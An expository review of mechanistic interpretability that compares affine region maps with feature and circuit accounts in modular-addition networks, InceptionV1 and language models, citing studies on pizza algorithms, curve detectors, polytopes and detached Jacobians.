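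If cos d is negative, the other half of the units is on, and the gates record the point opposite s. This is still the right midpoint, the one on the shorter arc between the numbers. The shorter arc from 22 to 9, for example, runs through 0 and has ten steps, so its midpoint is again at 4. Doubling 4 gives 8, which is 22 + 9 − 23.

Zhong and colleagues had already named this scheme the "pizza" algorithm in 2023. They distinguished it from the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described in another small transformer. In the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, the strength of the signal depends on d, because two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle almost cancel. With p = 23 and k = 1, the signal for numbers 11 steps apart is about 7 per cent as strong as for two equal numbers.

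### An integral made of ReLUs

Both earlier groups treated the hidden layer as a black box. They described what went in and what came out, and checked the relation by running the network on every pair. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the ReLUs produce it. When many units have evenly spread phases, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral over φ. Leaving out the common factor 2 cos d, and writing θ = s + φ and u = ωc − 2s, the integral is

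```
∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ       (φ over the full circle)

  = ∫ cos θ · cos(u + 2θ) dθ             (θ from −π/2 to π/2, where units are on)
  = cos u · ∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ          (the sine part cancels by symmetry)
  = (2/3) cos(ωc − 2s)
```

Since 2s = ω(x + y), the result is largest when c equals x + y modulo p. If cos d is negative, the integral runs over the other half of the circle. Moving φ by half a turn moves 2φ by a full turn, which leaves the output weights unchanged, so the result is the same.

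Without the gates, every unit would pass on z itself, and the integral of cos(s + φ) cos(ωc + 2φ) over the full circle would be zero for every c. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and the z/2 term contributes nothing, the whole answer comes from |z|/2, which equals z/2 when the gate is open and −z/2 when it is closed.

He and colleagues tested this on their trained network by replacing the ReLU with other functions and leaving the weights unchanged. With the absolute value, z², z⁴ or the exponential function, the network still answered every pair correctly. With z itself, accuracy fell to 4.1 per cent, about the level of guessing, and with z³ it fell to 3.6 per cent. The integral account predicts this difference, because a function without an even part gives zero when the phases are evenly spread. A list of affine maps can't be used to predict the effect of changing the nonlinearity.

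Someone who sees only which units are on can work out the midpoint of the active half, and from it the sum, but the output layer also depends on the active units' graded values, which are largest in the middle of that half. If every active unit sent a 1 instead of its value, the integral of cos(u + 2θ) over the half circle would be zero, and all the scores would be equal.

### The affine map of one region

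Now freeze the gates at their values for some pair with cos d > 0. The entry of the region's map that connects the number j to the answer c is the sum, over the active units, of the input weight for j times the output weight for c:

```
A[c,j] = ∫ cos(ωc + 2φ) cos(ωj + φ) dφ                  (over active units)

  = ½ ∫ [cos(ω(c−j) − s + θ) + cos(ω(c+j) − 3s + 3θ)] dθ

(θ from −π/2 to π/2)
  = cos(ω(c−j) − s) − (1/3) cos(ω(c+j) − 3s)
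```

The map has no constant term because the network has no biases. The score of c is A[c,x] + A[c,y], so x and y contribute separately and the map does not combine them. The sum x + y enters only through s, which the gates fixed before the map was written down.

For the pair (3, 5), s = 4ω. The map gives the answer 8 a score of 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, which is the highest, and all 23 scores match the network's exactly. Apply the same map to (10, 12), whose sum is 22:

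```
score of 14:    A[14,10] + A[14,12] =  1.33 + 1.11 =  2.44
score of 22:    A[22,10] + A[22,12] = −0.80 − 0.39 = −1.19
```

The map answers 14. The network itself, whose gates have moved to the midpoint 11, answers 22.

For smaller changes the map does better. If the new pair has its midpoint at s + δ, then apart from a common factor the two sets of scores are

```
network:       cos(u − 2δ)
frozen map:    cos u cos δ + 2 sin u sin δ
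```

with u = ωc − 2s as before. To first order in δ, both equal cos u + 2δ sin u. They have to agree to that order, since the map is the network's derivative. In this network the agreement lasts for a few steps:

| Pair | Correct answer | Answer of the map taken at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 6) | 11 | 11 |
| (5, 7) | 12 | 11 |
| (10, 12) | 22 | 14 |

The pair (2, 6) is the only one of these four that lies in the same region as (3, 5). In a one-frequency network with many units, a region contains all the pairs with the same midpoint. There are 46 midpoints, 23 on the numbers and 23 halfway between them, so there are 46 regions of 11 or 12 pairs each. All the pairs in a region have the same sum, so the correct answer is the same throughout the region where a map is guaranteed to be exact, and no addition is needed there. Additional frequencies can only make the regions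 smaller.

The maps are also a long description of the network. Each has 23 × 23 = 529 entries, so the 46 maps contain 24,334 numbers. A table of every score for every input pair has 529 × 23 = 12,167, half as many. Two cosines and the spacing of the phases describe the same network in one line.

We could still learn a good deal by comparing the maps. The map for a midpoint t steps further round is the same matrix, with every j moved by t and every c moved by 2t. This regularity is the doubling rule as it appears in the maps, and finding it would be the same kind of discovery as finding the nested subspaces of the denoisers. But we wouldn't know from it which units register the midpoint, so we couldn't predict the effect of silencing the units that are on at (3, 5). By the mechanism above, silencing them would make every score for (3, 5) zero. The network would still output 8 for (10, 21),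 because that pair has its midpoint on the opposite side of the circle and uses the other half of the units.

### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Real networks have finitely many units, and their phases are not perfectly spaced. Yip and colleagues measured how much this matters in a one-layer transformer with p = 59. They fixed its attention to average the two numbers, which left a layer of 512 ReLU units as the only nonlinear step. After training on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs, the network answered every pair correctly.

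The network used four frequencies, k = 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most units, a single frequency explained more than 96 per cent of the variation in the input to the ReLU and more than 98 per cent of the variation in the output weights. The output phases were almost exactly twice the input phases. Yip and colleagues picture each unit as a rectangle under the curve being integrated. The curve's value at the unit's phase gives the rectangle's height, and the size of the unit's weights gives its width. The total area of the rectangles differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

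They then trained another 150 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from units dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 units failed this check. Among the 100, 78 showed close phase doubling at every frequency, and 54 met a criterion for evenly spread phases. The integration error was below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies in these networks. So the mechanism is common under this training set-up but not universal, and the remaining networks may work slightly differently.

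The pizza formula also gave an incomplete account of the main network. It predicts that the scores shrink when x and y are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, but the clock formula, which has no such factor, explained 98 per cent of the scores' variation, against 86 per cent for the pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |z|/2 part of each ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, explaining 99 per cent against 85 per cent for the clock formula. Something in the linear half, z/2, was therefore compensating for the weak signals from nearly opposite inputs.

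The cause was a small second wave in most units' input weights, with twice the main frequency and a phase of 2φ + π. Taken on its own, it changes the score of c by an amount proportional to

```
−cos(2d) · cos(ω(x + y − c))  =  −½ [cos(ω(c − 2x)) + cos(ω(c − 2y))]
```

When x and y are nearly opposite, cos d is close to 0 but cos 2d is close to −1, so the correction supports the right answer just where the main signal is weak. The right-hand side shows that the correction also lowers the scores of 2x and 2y. These are the highest-scoring wrong answers, at least in the version of the network that He and colleagues analysed, which has z² in place of the ReLU and represents all frequencies equally. In that version, the scores peak at x + y, with false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y.

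The correction is a contribution from x plus a contribution from y, and does not involve s. The same linear map describes it for every pair, so an affine description suits this part of the network. This part is minor, because the network would still work with |z|/2 alone.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Yip and colleagues wanted a stricter test than a good fit, and took one from Gross and colleagues' 2024 work on compact proofs. The test is to use an explanation to prove a bound on what the network does over all its inputs, then count how much computation the proof needs. The baseline is to run the network on every input, which proves its behaviour perfectly but requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to rely on some claim about how the network works, and if that claim is false or irrelevant, the bound will be useless. Gross and colleagues tried this on small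 transformers that find the largest of several integers and have attention but no ReLU layer.

For the addition network, the proof goes through the rectangles:

1. Sort the units of one frequency by phase, and turn their weights into rectangle widths.
2. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever x, y and c are. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the unit's phase.
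3. Add up these worst cases, together with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

The calculation processes each unit once and does not run the network on any input pair. For the four frequencies, it gives upper bounds on the relative error of between 0.48 and 0.70. Any bound below 1 is informative, because an uninformed guess of zero for the integral would have a relative error of 1. In the other trained networks where the mechanism was present, the median bound was 47 per cent of the error from that guess.

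The bound of 0.70 is still far above the measured error of 0.05. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their own incomplete understanding. When one stretch of the curve has too many rectangles and the next has too few, the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues have no computationally efficient way to account for this. The proof also omits some smaller terms, such as the biases and the connections that bypass the hidden layer, and it doesn't show that the network's answers are right. With p = 59 and a single frequency, the runner-up's score is only 0.6 per cent below the winner's, so a bound of 0.48 is too loose to prove which is higher. The network separates the two scores by adding up four frequencies.

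The test is useful here mainly because it applies equally to both kinds of explanation. Using affine maps to prove something about all input pairs requires finding the gates for each pair, which takes as much computation as running the network. The maps are exact on each region, but that doesn't shorten the proof.

### Why training arrives at one wave per unit

None of this explains how the waves got there, which is the other sense of asking why the gates are as they are. He and colleagues studied the early part of training, when all the weights are still small. A unit's random initial weights contain a mixture of every frequency. Let α and β be the amplitudes of one frequency in the unit's input and output weights, φ and ψ its phases there, and D = 2φ − ψ its misalignment. Then, approximately,

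```
dα/dt =  2p αβ cos D
dβ/dt =  p α² cos D
dD/dt = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D
```

Each of these equations involves only one frequency in one unit, so at first each wave grows independently. A wave grows faster when its phases are nearly aligned, and its growth accelerates because the rates depend on α and β. One frequency soon outgrows the others in the same unit. He et al. prove that, if all the amplitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment becomes dominant with high probability. They call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

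The proof assumes that the activation function is z². The result for ReLU is weaker and covers a single training step. If a unit already has one frequency, the step mostly strengthens that frequency, but it also strengthens multiples of it, by about 1/r² as much for the r-th multiple.

Many frequencies and well-spread phases help lower the network's loss. He and colleagues built predictors directly from the formula, each with 128 units. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 on average with four and practically zero with all 11. When they used every frequency but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82.

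This analysis assumes that waves are the right way to split up the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the training data. For a fixed x, the correct answer is y moved x places round the circle. At small weights, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data through these shifts, and shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves of different frequencies don't mix. The derivation needs an activation function that is smooth near zero, which ReLU is not, and the main experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

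### Square waves, and an algorithm under the noise

The shape of the waves depends on the set-up. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden units for p = 97 and gave x and y separate input weights. Most units again had a single frequency, and the phase of the output weights was the sum of the two input phases. (The doubled phase in He et al. is the special case where the two input phases are equal.) But the input weights were nearly square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of cosines.

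In an idealised version, every input weight is +1 or −1. A unit's input is then 2, 0 or −2, and the unit is on only if both numbers fall in the half of the circle it responds to. It outputs 2 when on and 0 when off, so its output indicates only whether its gate is open. The score of an answer is a weighted count of open gates. The gates therefore carry the answer without the graded values that the cosine network needs.

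Swaroop suggests that training favours square waves because they suit ReLU slightly better. Networks built by hand with 256 units averaged 98.5 per cent accuracy with square input waves and 97.9 per cent with cosines. This preference doesn't explain why He and colleagues found cosines in networks that also used ReLU. The two results may be linked, because a square wave is a cosine plus smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency (three times, five times and so on), and the input weights in He and colleagues' ReLU experiments also had components at just those multiples.

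In the more surprising experiment, Swaroop trained networks on 30 per cent of the pairs and gave some of those pairs random wrong labels. Networks trained on clean labels answered 99.98 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly, but those trained with 30 per cent of the labels wrong answered 0.40 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read off each unit's frequency and phases, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the network from ideal square and cosine waves. The rebuilt networks answered 95.8 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent, so the procedure alone does not produce the correct answers.

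Rebuilding also worked on partly trained networks. Networks trained on this task often show "grokking", which means they fit the training examples early and only much later start to get new ones right. With clean labels, networks that had reached the point of learning the training pairs had zero accuracy on new pairs, but their rebuilt versions reached 85 per cent. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already largely present.

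The rebuilt network disagrees with the noisy one on almost every held-out pair, so it describes the noisy network's behaviour poorly. An exact affine map would reproduce every wrong answer, but it would not show that the same weights contain most of a correct algorithm. The waves show that algorithm but not what overrides it, so neither description of the noisy network is complete. The recipe can also fail. It gave 0.8 per cent for networks with tanh units, even though they had learned the task, because their phases follow a different rule.

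### Does a piecewise-linear network have a mechanism?

Some researchers doubt that a ReLU network has any mechanism beyond its affine pieces. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, distinguish explaining a network's external behaviour from understanding its inner workings. They argue that because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, "the intrinsic mechanism most likely does not exist". They instead propose the region maps, computed with OpenBox, as the explanation, and extend them to other networks by approximation. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They write that a ReLU network "learns no law", but approximates a function by placing many affine pieces side by side.

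The addition networks are piecewise linear, and they have a mechanism. Piecewise linearity doesn't limit how the affine pieces are related, and here one rule generates all of them. The rule led to correct predictions about swapped activation functions, and to an error bound that covers every pair without running the network on any. These results would be hard to explain if the rule described nothing in the network. They count against a reply Dong and colleagues could make, that the rule is only a convenient summary and the network really consists of the pieces. Dong and colleagues also ask that an explanation hold over the whole domain. In the one-frequency network, a region map covers at most 12 pairs, while the integral covers all 529.

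Le Mouël and colleagues add that what a network learns does not extend outside the range of its data. Their example is a recurrent network that learned to predict a vibrating system, but whose predictions drifted off when the driving force changed. Swaroop's clean networks are a counterexample to the general claim. They were trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and correctly answered nearly all the rest, even though, with separate one-hot inputs, no blend of training pairs produces a new pair. However, Le Mouël and colleagues limit their argument to networks used as scientific models, and the addition networks don't contradict the vibration example. The addition networks also can't handle numbers they weren't built for, since a network for p = 97 has no input for the number 100.

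One example shows that a piecewise-linear network can have a mechanism, but not that most of them do. Even with p = 97, the task has only 9,409 pairs, which would fit in a lookup table, and the researchers knew the right answer to each in advance. The task's symmetry also suggests waves before anyone looks at the weights. Even with these advantages, the accounts of these networks are all approximate, some trained networks don't fit them, and Yip and colleagues describe their method as highly labour-intensive. An image classifier has far more units, and nobody has a formula for whether a picture shows a dog.

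## InceptionV1: regions and circuits in one image classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, published by Google researchers in 2014, that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. Nobody can derive its weights from a formula, as one nearly can for a network that does modular addition, but researchers have described its inner workings in two different ways. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes features and circuits, while *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from regions.

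The original InceptionV1 is not strictly piecewise affine. Its early layers include local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a number that depends on the activations of other units at the same position. This divisor changes with the image, so fixing every gate still doesn't leave a single affine function. If we also fix the divisors at their values for one image, the resulting map is affine but generally exact only for that image. The layer's effect isn't negligible, since Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that small errors in a copy of it changed the network's behaviour significantly.

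From any layer after the normalisation up to the class scores, the network is piecewise affine, provided that the activation pattern also records which input each max-pooling unit passes on. Black and colleagues measured their regions from late layers, after the normalisation. They used a PyTorch version of the network with batch normalisation, which the original lacks, so the two groups studied the same architecture but not exactly the same network. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies and shifts by fixed amounts, so it is affine.

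### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues look for features in single units where possible and otherwise in combinations of units. Their best-studied example is a family of units in an early layer called mixed3b, which respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

Some of the evidence comes from changing or selecting the input. Images optimised to activate one of these units contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Drawn curves activate it only when they are near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as the next unit's began.

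The rest of the evidence comes from the weights. Early curve detectors in the previous layer connect to the full curve detectors through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early and a full detector prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the full detector responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so an explanation of one detector applies to the whole family.

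This also explains a curve detector's gate. The unit is on when enough well-aligned pieces outweigh the badly aligned ones. In OpenBox's boundary features, the same condition would be, at best, an inequality on thousands of pixel values.

The account is approximate, though. Each detector has many smaller connections that Olah and colleagues don't understand. The 5 × 5 grid also comes from multiplying two layers of weights while ignoring the ReLU between them, which treats the units in between as always on. The grid is therefore a rough description of the connection that applies to every image, unlike an affine map, which would have those units' gates right for one image.

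### Two pathways for a dog's head

One circuit that Olah and colleagues describe spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Over three layers, the units in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Both pathways then excite units in the final layer, which therefore respond to a head facing either way. The circuit is sensitive to how the parts are arranged. For example, units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. A simpler method would have been to respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

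A small model shows what one affine map would reveal about such a circuit. Let l and r be the evidence from earlier layers for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

```
left  = ReLU(l − r)
right = ReLU(r − l)
head  = left + right
```

For a left-facing dog with l = 3 and r = 1, the left unit has the value 2, the right unit is off, and the output is 2. The map is head = l − r. If we delete the right unit, the output and the map for this input stay the same. But for a right-facing dog with l = 1 and r = 3, the complete model outputs 2 and the reduced one outputs 0. A unit that is off adds nothing to the map, so the map for one left-facing dog can't show that a second pathway exists.

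The map could even mislead. It gives r a weight of −1, which looks as if right-facing heads count as evidence against a dog. This is true only while the evidence for a left-facing head is stronger. (When l and r are equal the output is 0, which fits Olah and colleagues' remark that the real circuit behaves partly like XOR.)

The second map, for the right-facing dog, is head = r − l, so the two maps together show that the model responds to both directions. They don't establish that it has two pathways, because different hidden units could compute the same function, as with networks A and B.

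In the real circuit, some right-facing units may stay on when the photograph shows a left-facing dog. The map then includes their effects, but only summed with those of every other active path. The map also has many times more entries than the network has weights. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the row for one output has 150,528 entries, so the map for all 1,000 classes has about 150 million.

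Olah and colleagues also mention that eyes, fur and other parts of a head affect the later units through more direct routes. Silencing one pathway would therefore probably weaken the response without removing it. They published the circuit before testing it by editing the weights, which they described as future work, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the curve detectors.

### A curve detector built by hand

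*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the curve detectors back through the first five convolutional layers to the pixels and sorts the units of each layer into families. Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle, feed rough line detectors. These feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into the full curve detectors. To test this explanation, one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to carry out these steps, without consulting the trained weights.

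The hand-set units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit contains about 50,000 parameters, but one person could reproduce its main behaviour from a short description because most of the units are rotated copies of each other. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares the work to the way biologists explain a mechanism by breaking it into parts, finding out what each part does, and sometimes building a model from the parts to see whether it behaves like the original.

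The test has limits. The trained detectors respond to curves in many colours and textures, but the hand-set ones were much less robust to such changes. Similar responses to drawn curves are also only behavioural evidence, and networks with different internals can behave alike. The argument that InceptionV1 detects curves this way therefore also depends on the trained weights, which have the arrangement the explanation describes.

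Black and colleagues add that replacing the original network's trained curve detectors with hand-coded ones reduced performance only slightly. This is encouraging, but they don't give the size of the drop. To interpret it, we would also need to know how much removing the curve detectors lowers performance.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises a more general objection to circuits that researchers draw by hand. One of the Circuits project's diagrams shows a car detector that combines windows, wheels and car bodies from the previous layer. What justified choosing those connections, and how well would the detector work with only those? The paper proposes removing connections automatically and measuring how much of the unit's original response remains. This seems to me the right standard for any circuit, including the dog-head circuit, but it would be unfair to apply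 it only to circuits. An affine map includes the effect of every open connection without identifying any of them.

Some evidence also suggests that the curve circuit is not peculiar to InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a detector for upper-half curves in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. Colour-contrast features combined into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors into a more complex curve detector.

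### Units with several meanings

The most serious objection to these circuits is that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a common property and concluded that there wasn't one. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues call polysemantic units a major challenge for their approach.

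The car detector shows how this can happen. In layer mixed4c, a unit responds to windows above wheels and seems to detect only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. But a circuit diagram that labels those units "dog" would be wrong whenever the photograph shows a car.

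Gorton tried to solve the problem with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In mixed3b, this produced features that matched the known curve detectors and others that filled gaps between their orientations. The original account, which considered single units, had missed the gap-filling features. A unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. The third weakened as Gorton increased the penalty for using many features at once, which suggests that it came from the method rather than the network. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

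Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that even these features are fragments. They trained a dictionary whose entries are small blocks of directions instead of single directions, and found one block that stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's activity followed a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the activity's variance. Some curve units respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues say this is because those units follow the wave that repeats twice per turn.

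Researchers have revised the variables of the best-understood circuit in InceptionV1 twice, first from units to a larger set of directions and then to a single loop. In all three versions, the layer represents the orientation of curves, using information from lines and curves detected in earlier layers. The versions differ on where the network stores this information and how many parts the representation has. Fel and colleagues' evidence for the loop comes from patterns of activation, so it doesn't establish that later layers use the loop as one feature.

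In deeper layers, where some units respond to both cars and dogs, the objection is more damaging because researchers have fewer independent ways to check what a unit represents.

### Regions instead of directions

Black and colleagues take polysemantic units as a reason to look for a different basic element of description. Replacing units with directions doesn't fully solve the problem, because if a layer represents more features than it has units, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so some of them partly overlap.

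Gates can stop these overlaps from causing errors. Suppose unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) detects car wheels, the one thing both respond to. Its gate is off when only one of the two units has the value 1 and on when both do.

Black and colleagues' other reason is that scaling up all of a layer's activations can change the network's classification. When they did this for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, because the larger activations had switched some gates in later layers. This shouldn't happen if a direction represents the meaning and its length represents only the strength.

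Within a region, the gates are fixed and both problems disappear, so Black and colleagues propose regions, which they call polytopes, as the basic units. These regions are convex, like those in the earlier sections, but they lie in the space of a hidden layer's activations instead of the space of images. An activation pattern then lists the gates from that layer onwards. For the late layer inception5a, this activation space has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 dimensions.

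Black and colleagues define a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and don't offer the map of one region as an explanation. This is an important difference from Re3. Neighbouring regions usually differ in the gate of one unit, so their maps are similar unless that unit has unusually large weights.

### Testing the polytope lens

If regions capture meaning, groups of nearby regions should each have one meaning, even where units have several. Black and colleagues first clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and found that most clusters had one meaning, such as a type of animal. They then clustered activation patterns in GPT2-small, an early language model, using only whether each unit was above or below its threshold. GPT2-small uses a smooth activation function, so these are not exact gates. They measured the distance between two patterns by counting the units on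 which they differed. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different words for the patients in medical trials.

The patterns alone are enough for this, and the recognisable groups of handwritten 1s in Cheng and colleagues' REALM support that finding. But it's weak evidence that regions are better than directions. Black and colleagues expect any method that groups sufficiently close activations to find coherent clusters. When they extracted directions from a layer of GPT2-small, most of those also had one meaning.

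Black and colleagues next made a more specific prediction, that a network should place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes are usually further apart, so a simple count of boundaries would be misleading. They therefore counted the gates on which two images differ and divided that count by the distance between the images' activation vectors.

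In the trained InceptionV1, this boundary density was lower for pairs of images from the same class. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and an untrained network did not show it. But it was small, and Black and colleagues plot it on an axis that starts at 80 per cent of the average density. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output. They had expected this, because two photographs of dogs may share few lines and curves but both contain fur and a dog's face.

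The last prediction was that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. This was only partly correct. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero. When Black and colleagues scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the class still changed several times. So dense boundaries may mark the lower limit, but not the upper limit, of the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

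### What is missing from the region account

Black and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to group the regions into features that people can understand independently. Clustering assigns each activation to just one group, but a photograph can contain fur, a collar and grass at the same time. Covering every combination of 20 features that occur independently would take about a million clusters.

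They also haven't worked out how to relate the groups in one layer to those in the next. They suggest describing a "representational flow", in which a network brings together two photographs of cats that are far apart as pixels, or separates inputs that are close together but have different meanings. This would be closer to a mechanistic explanation than a list of maps is, but they present it as a direction for research. They say they aren't sure whether the benefits of regions outweigh the drawbacks.

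Their criticism of feature-level accounts still has merit. Even with the right set of features, each combination overlaps differently and may switch different gates. Often the only way to find out which units are on is to run the calculation. A circuit diagram with positive and negative connections doesn't solve this, and the 5 × 5 grids with their missing ReLU are a small example. Black and colleagues think a good account may eventually need both a dictionary of features and a description of the regions.

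### How many patterns a small transformer uses

The difficulty of grouping regions also arises outside large image classifiers. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted activation patterns in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The transformer takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs each bracket's type, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence has broken the matching rules. Each layer contains an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units.

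On 220,738 sampled inputs, the MLP in the first layer had 67,313 distinct activation patterns and the one in the second layer had 145,834. Each pattern occurred an average of 3.3 times in the first and 1.5 times in the second, so a larger sample would almost certainly have contained more patterns. Each pattern's map converts 64 numbers into 64 others, so it has 4,096 entries. The maps for the second MLP alone would contain nearly 600 million numbers, compared with 32,768 weights in the MLP itself.

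McCann's hand-written specification of the algorithm used only 15 MLP units, but the trained network used all 256 in each layer. McCann resolved the disagreement by adopting a specification made from the trained network. It keeps all the units, absorbs some normalisation factors into neighbouring weights, and adds notes on what each part does.

These notes may well be useful, but agreement between the specification and the network is not evidence for them. McCann acknowledges that the weight comparison is perfect by construction and that the tests of internal effects pass automatically. McCann also used one trained network to predict the effects of changing components in others trained from different starting points. Those tests could fail, and they did, with correlations between predicted and measured effects of 0.52 to 0.69, well below the required 0.99. *Curve Circuits* set the weights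 by hand from its explanation instead of taking them from the trained network, so the resulting units could have failed to respond to curves.

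## Language models: the detached Jacobian and the attribution graph

Fixing the gates isn't enough to turn a modern language model into an affine map. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. In each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture, attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP then processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Most MLPs now use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The model also divides vectors by their own size (normalization) and uses the activations to compute attention weights, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones.

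Researchers can still obtain a linear system by holding all these factors at the values they took on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model treated this way as "locally linear around that input". The methods differ in how they handle the intermediate steps. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, multiplies the steps together into one matrix for each input token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead record how each intermediate feature depends on earlier ones.

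### One matrix per token

Golden adapted the method used for bias-free denoisers to open language models, including the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. In normalization, Golden holds the divisor constant, and in attention the weights. A typical MLP unit in these models computes Swish(w·x) × (v·x), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts as a smooth gate. Golden holds the Swish factor constant and leaves v·x free to vary. The models have no biases in most places, so the result is

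```
y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + ... + Jₖxₖ
```

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the vector from which the model chooses the next token. Golden calls the matrices the detached Jacobian, because the software "detaches" the frozen factors, treating them as constants when it takes derivatives. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum matched the model's output with a relative error near 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the remaining error is probably rounding. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

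The matrices had very low rank, so a few singular vectors accounted for nearly all of their effect. To interpret these vectors, Golden looked up the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Llama 3.2 3B continues the prompt with "most", and its leading output vectors were closest to "most" and "one". Its input vectors were closest to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to tokens with no clear connection to it.

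Golden also computed the matrices up to each intermediate layer. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the words went from general bridge terms to places around San Francisco, and then to "Golden", the model's prediction. The tables leave out the early layers because the words there were unintelligible. Those layers may still compute something important, since looking up the nearest word only works if a layer represents information in roughly the same way as the vocabulary does.

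In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the matrices at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, asked what someone went to see in New York, answered with a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B put the bridge on a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon.

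### Why exactness at one input is cheap

In a ReLU network, the map with frozen gates is also the network's derivative, and it stays exact until a gate switches. Neither is true of a smooth activation function. Swish, for example, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Freezing that factor at z = 1 gives the map 0.731z, which matches Swish at that point but has the wrong slope. If z rises from 1 to 1.1, the map gives an increase of 0.073, but the true increase is 0.094.

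Golden says that the matrices reproduce the output only at the input they were computed for, and that they would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because they only receive embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but the exact map still covers only one of the model's possible inputs, whereas a region map of a ReLU network covers a neighbourhood.

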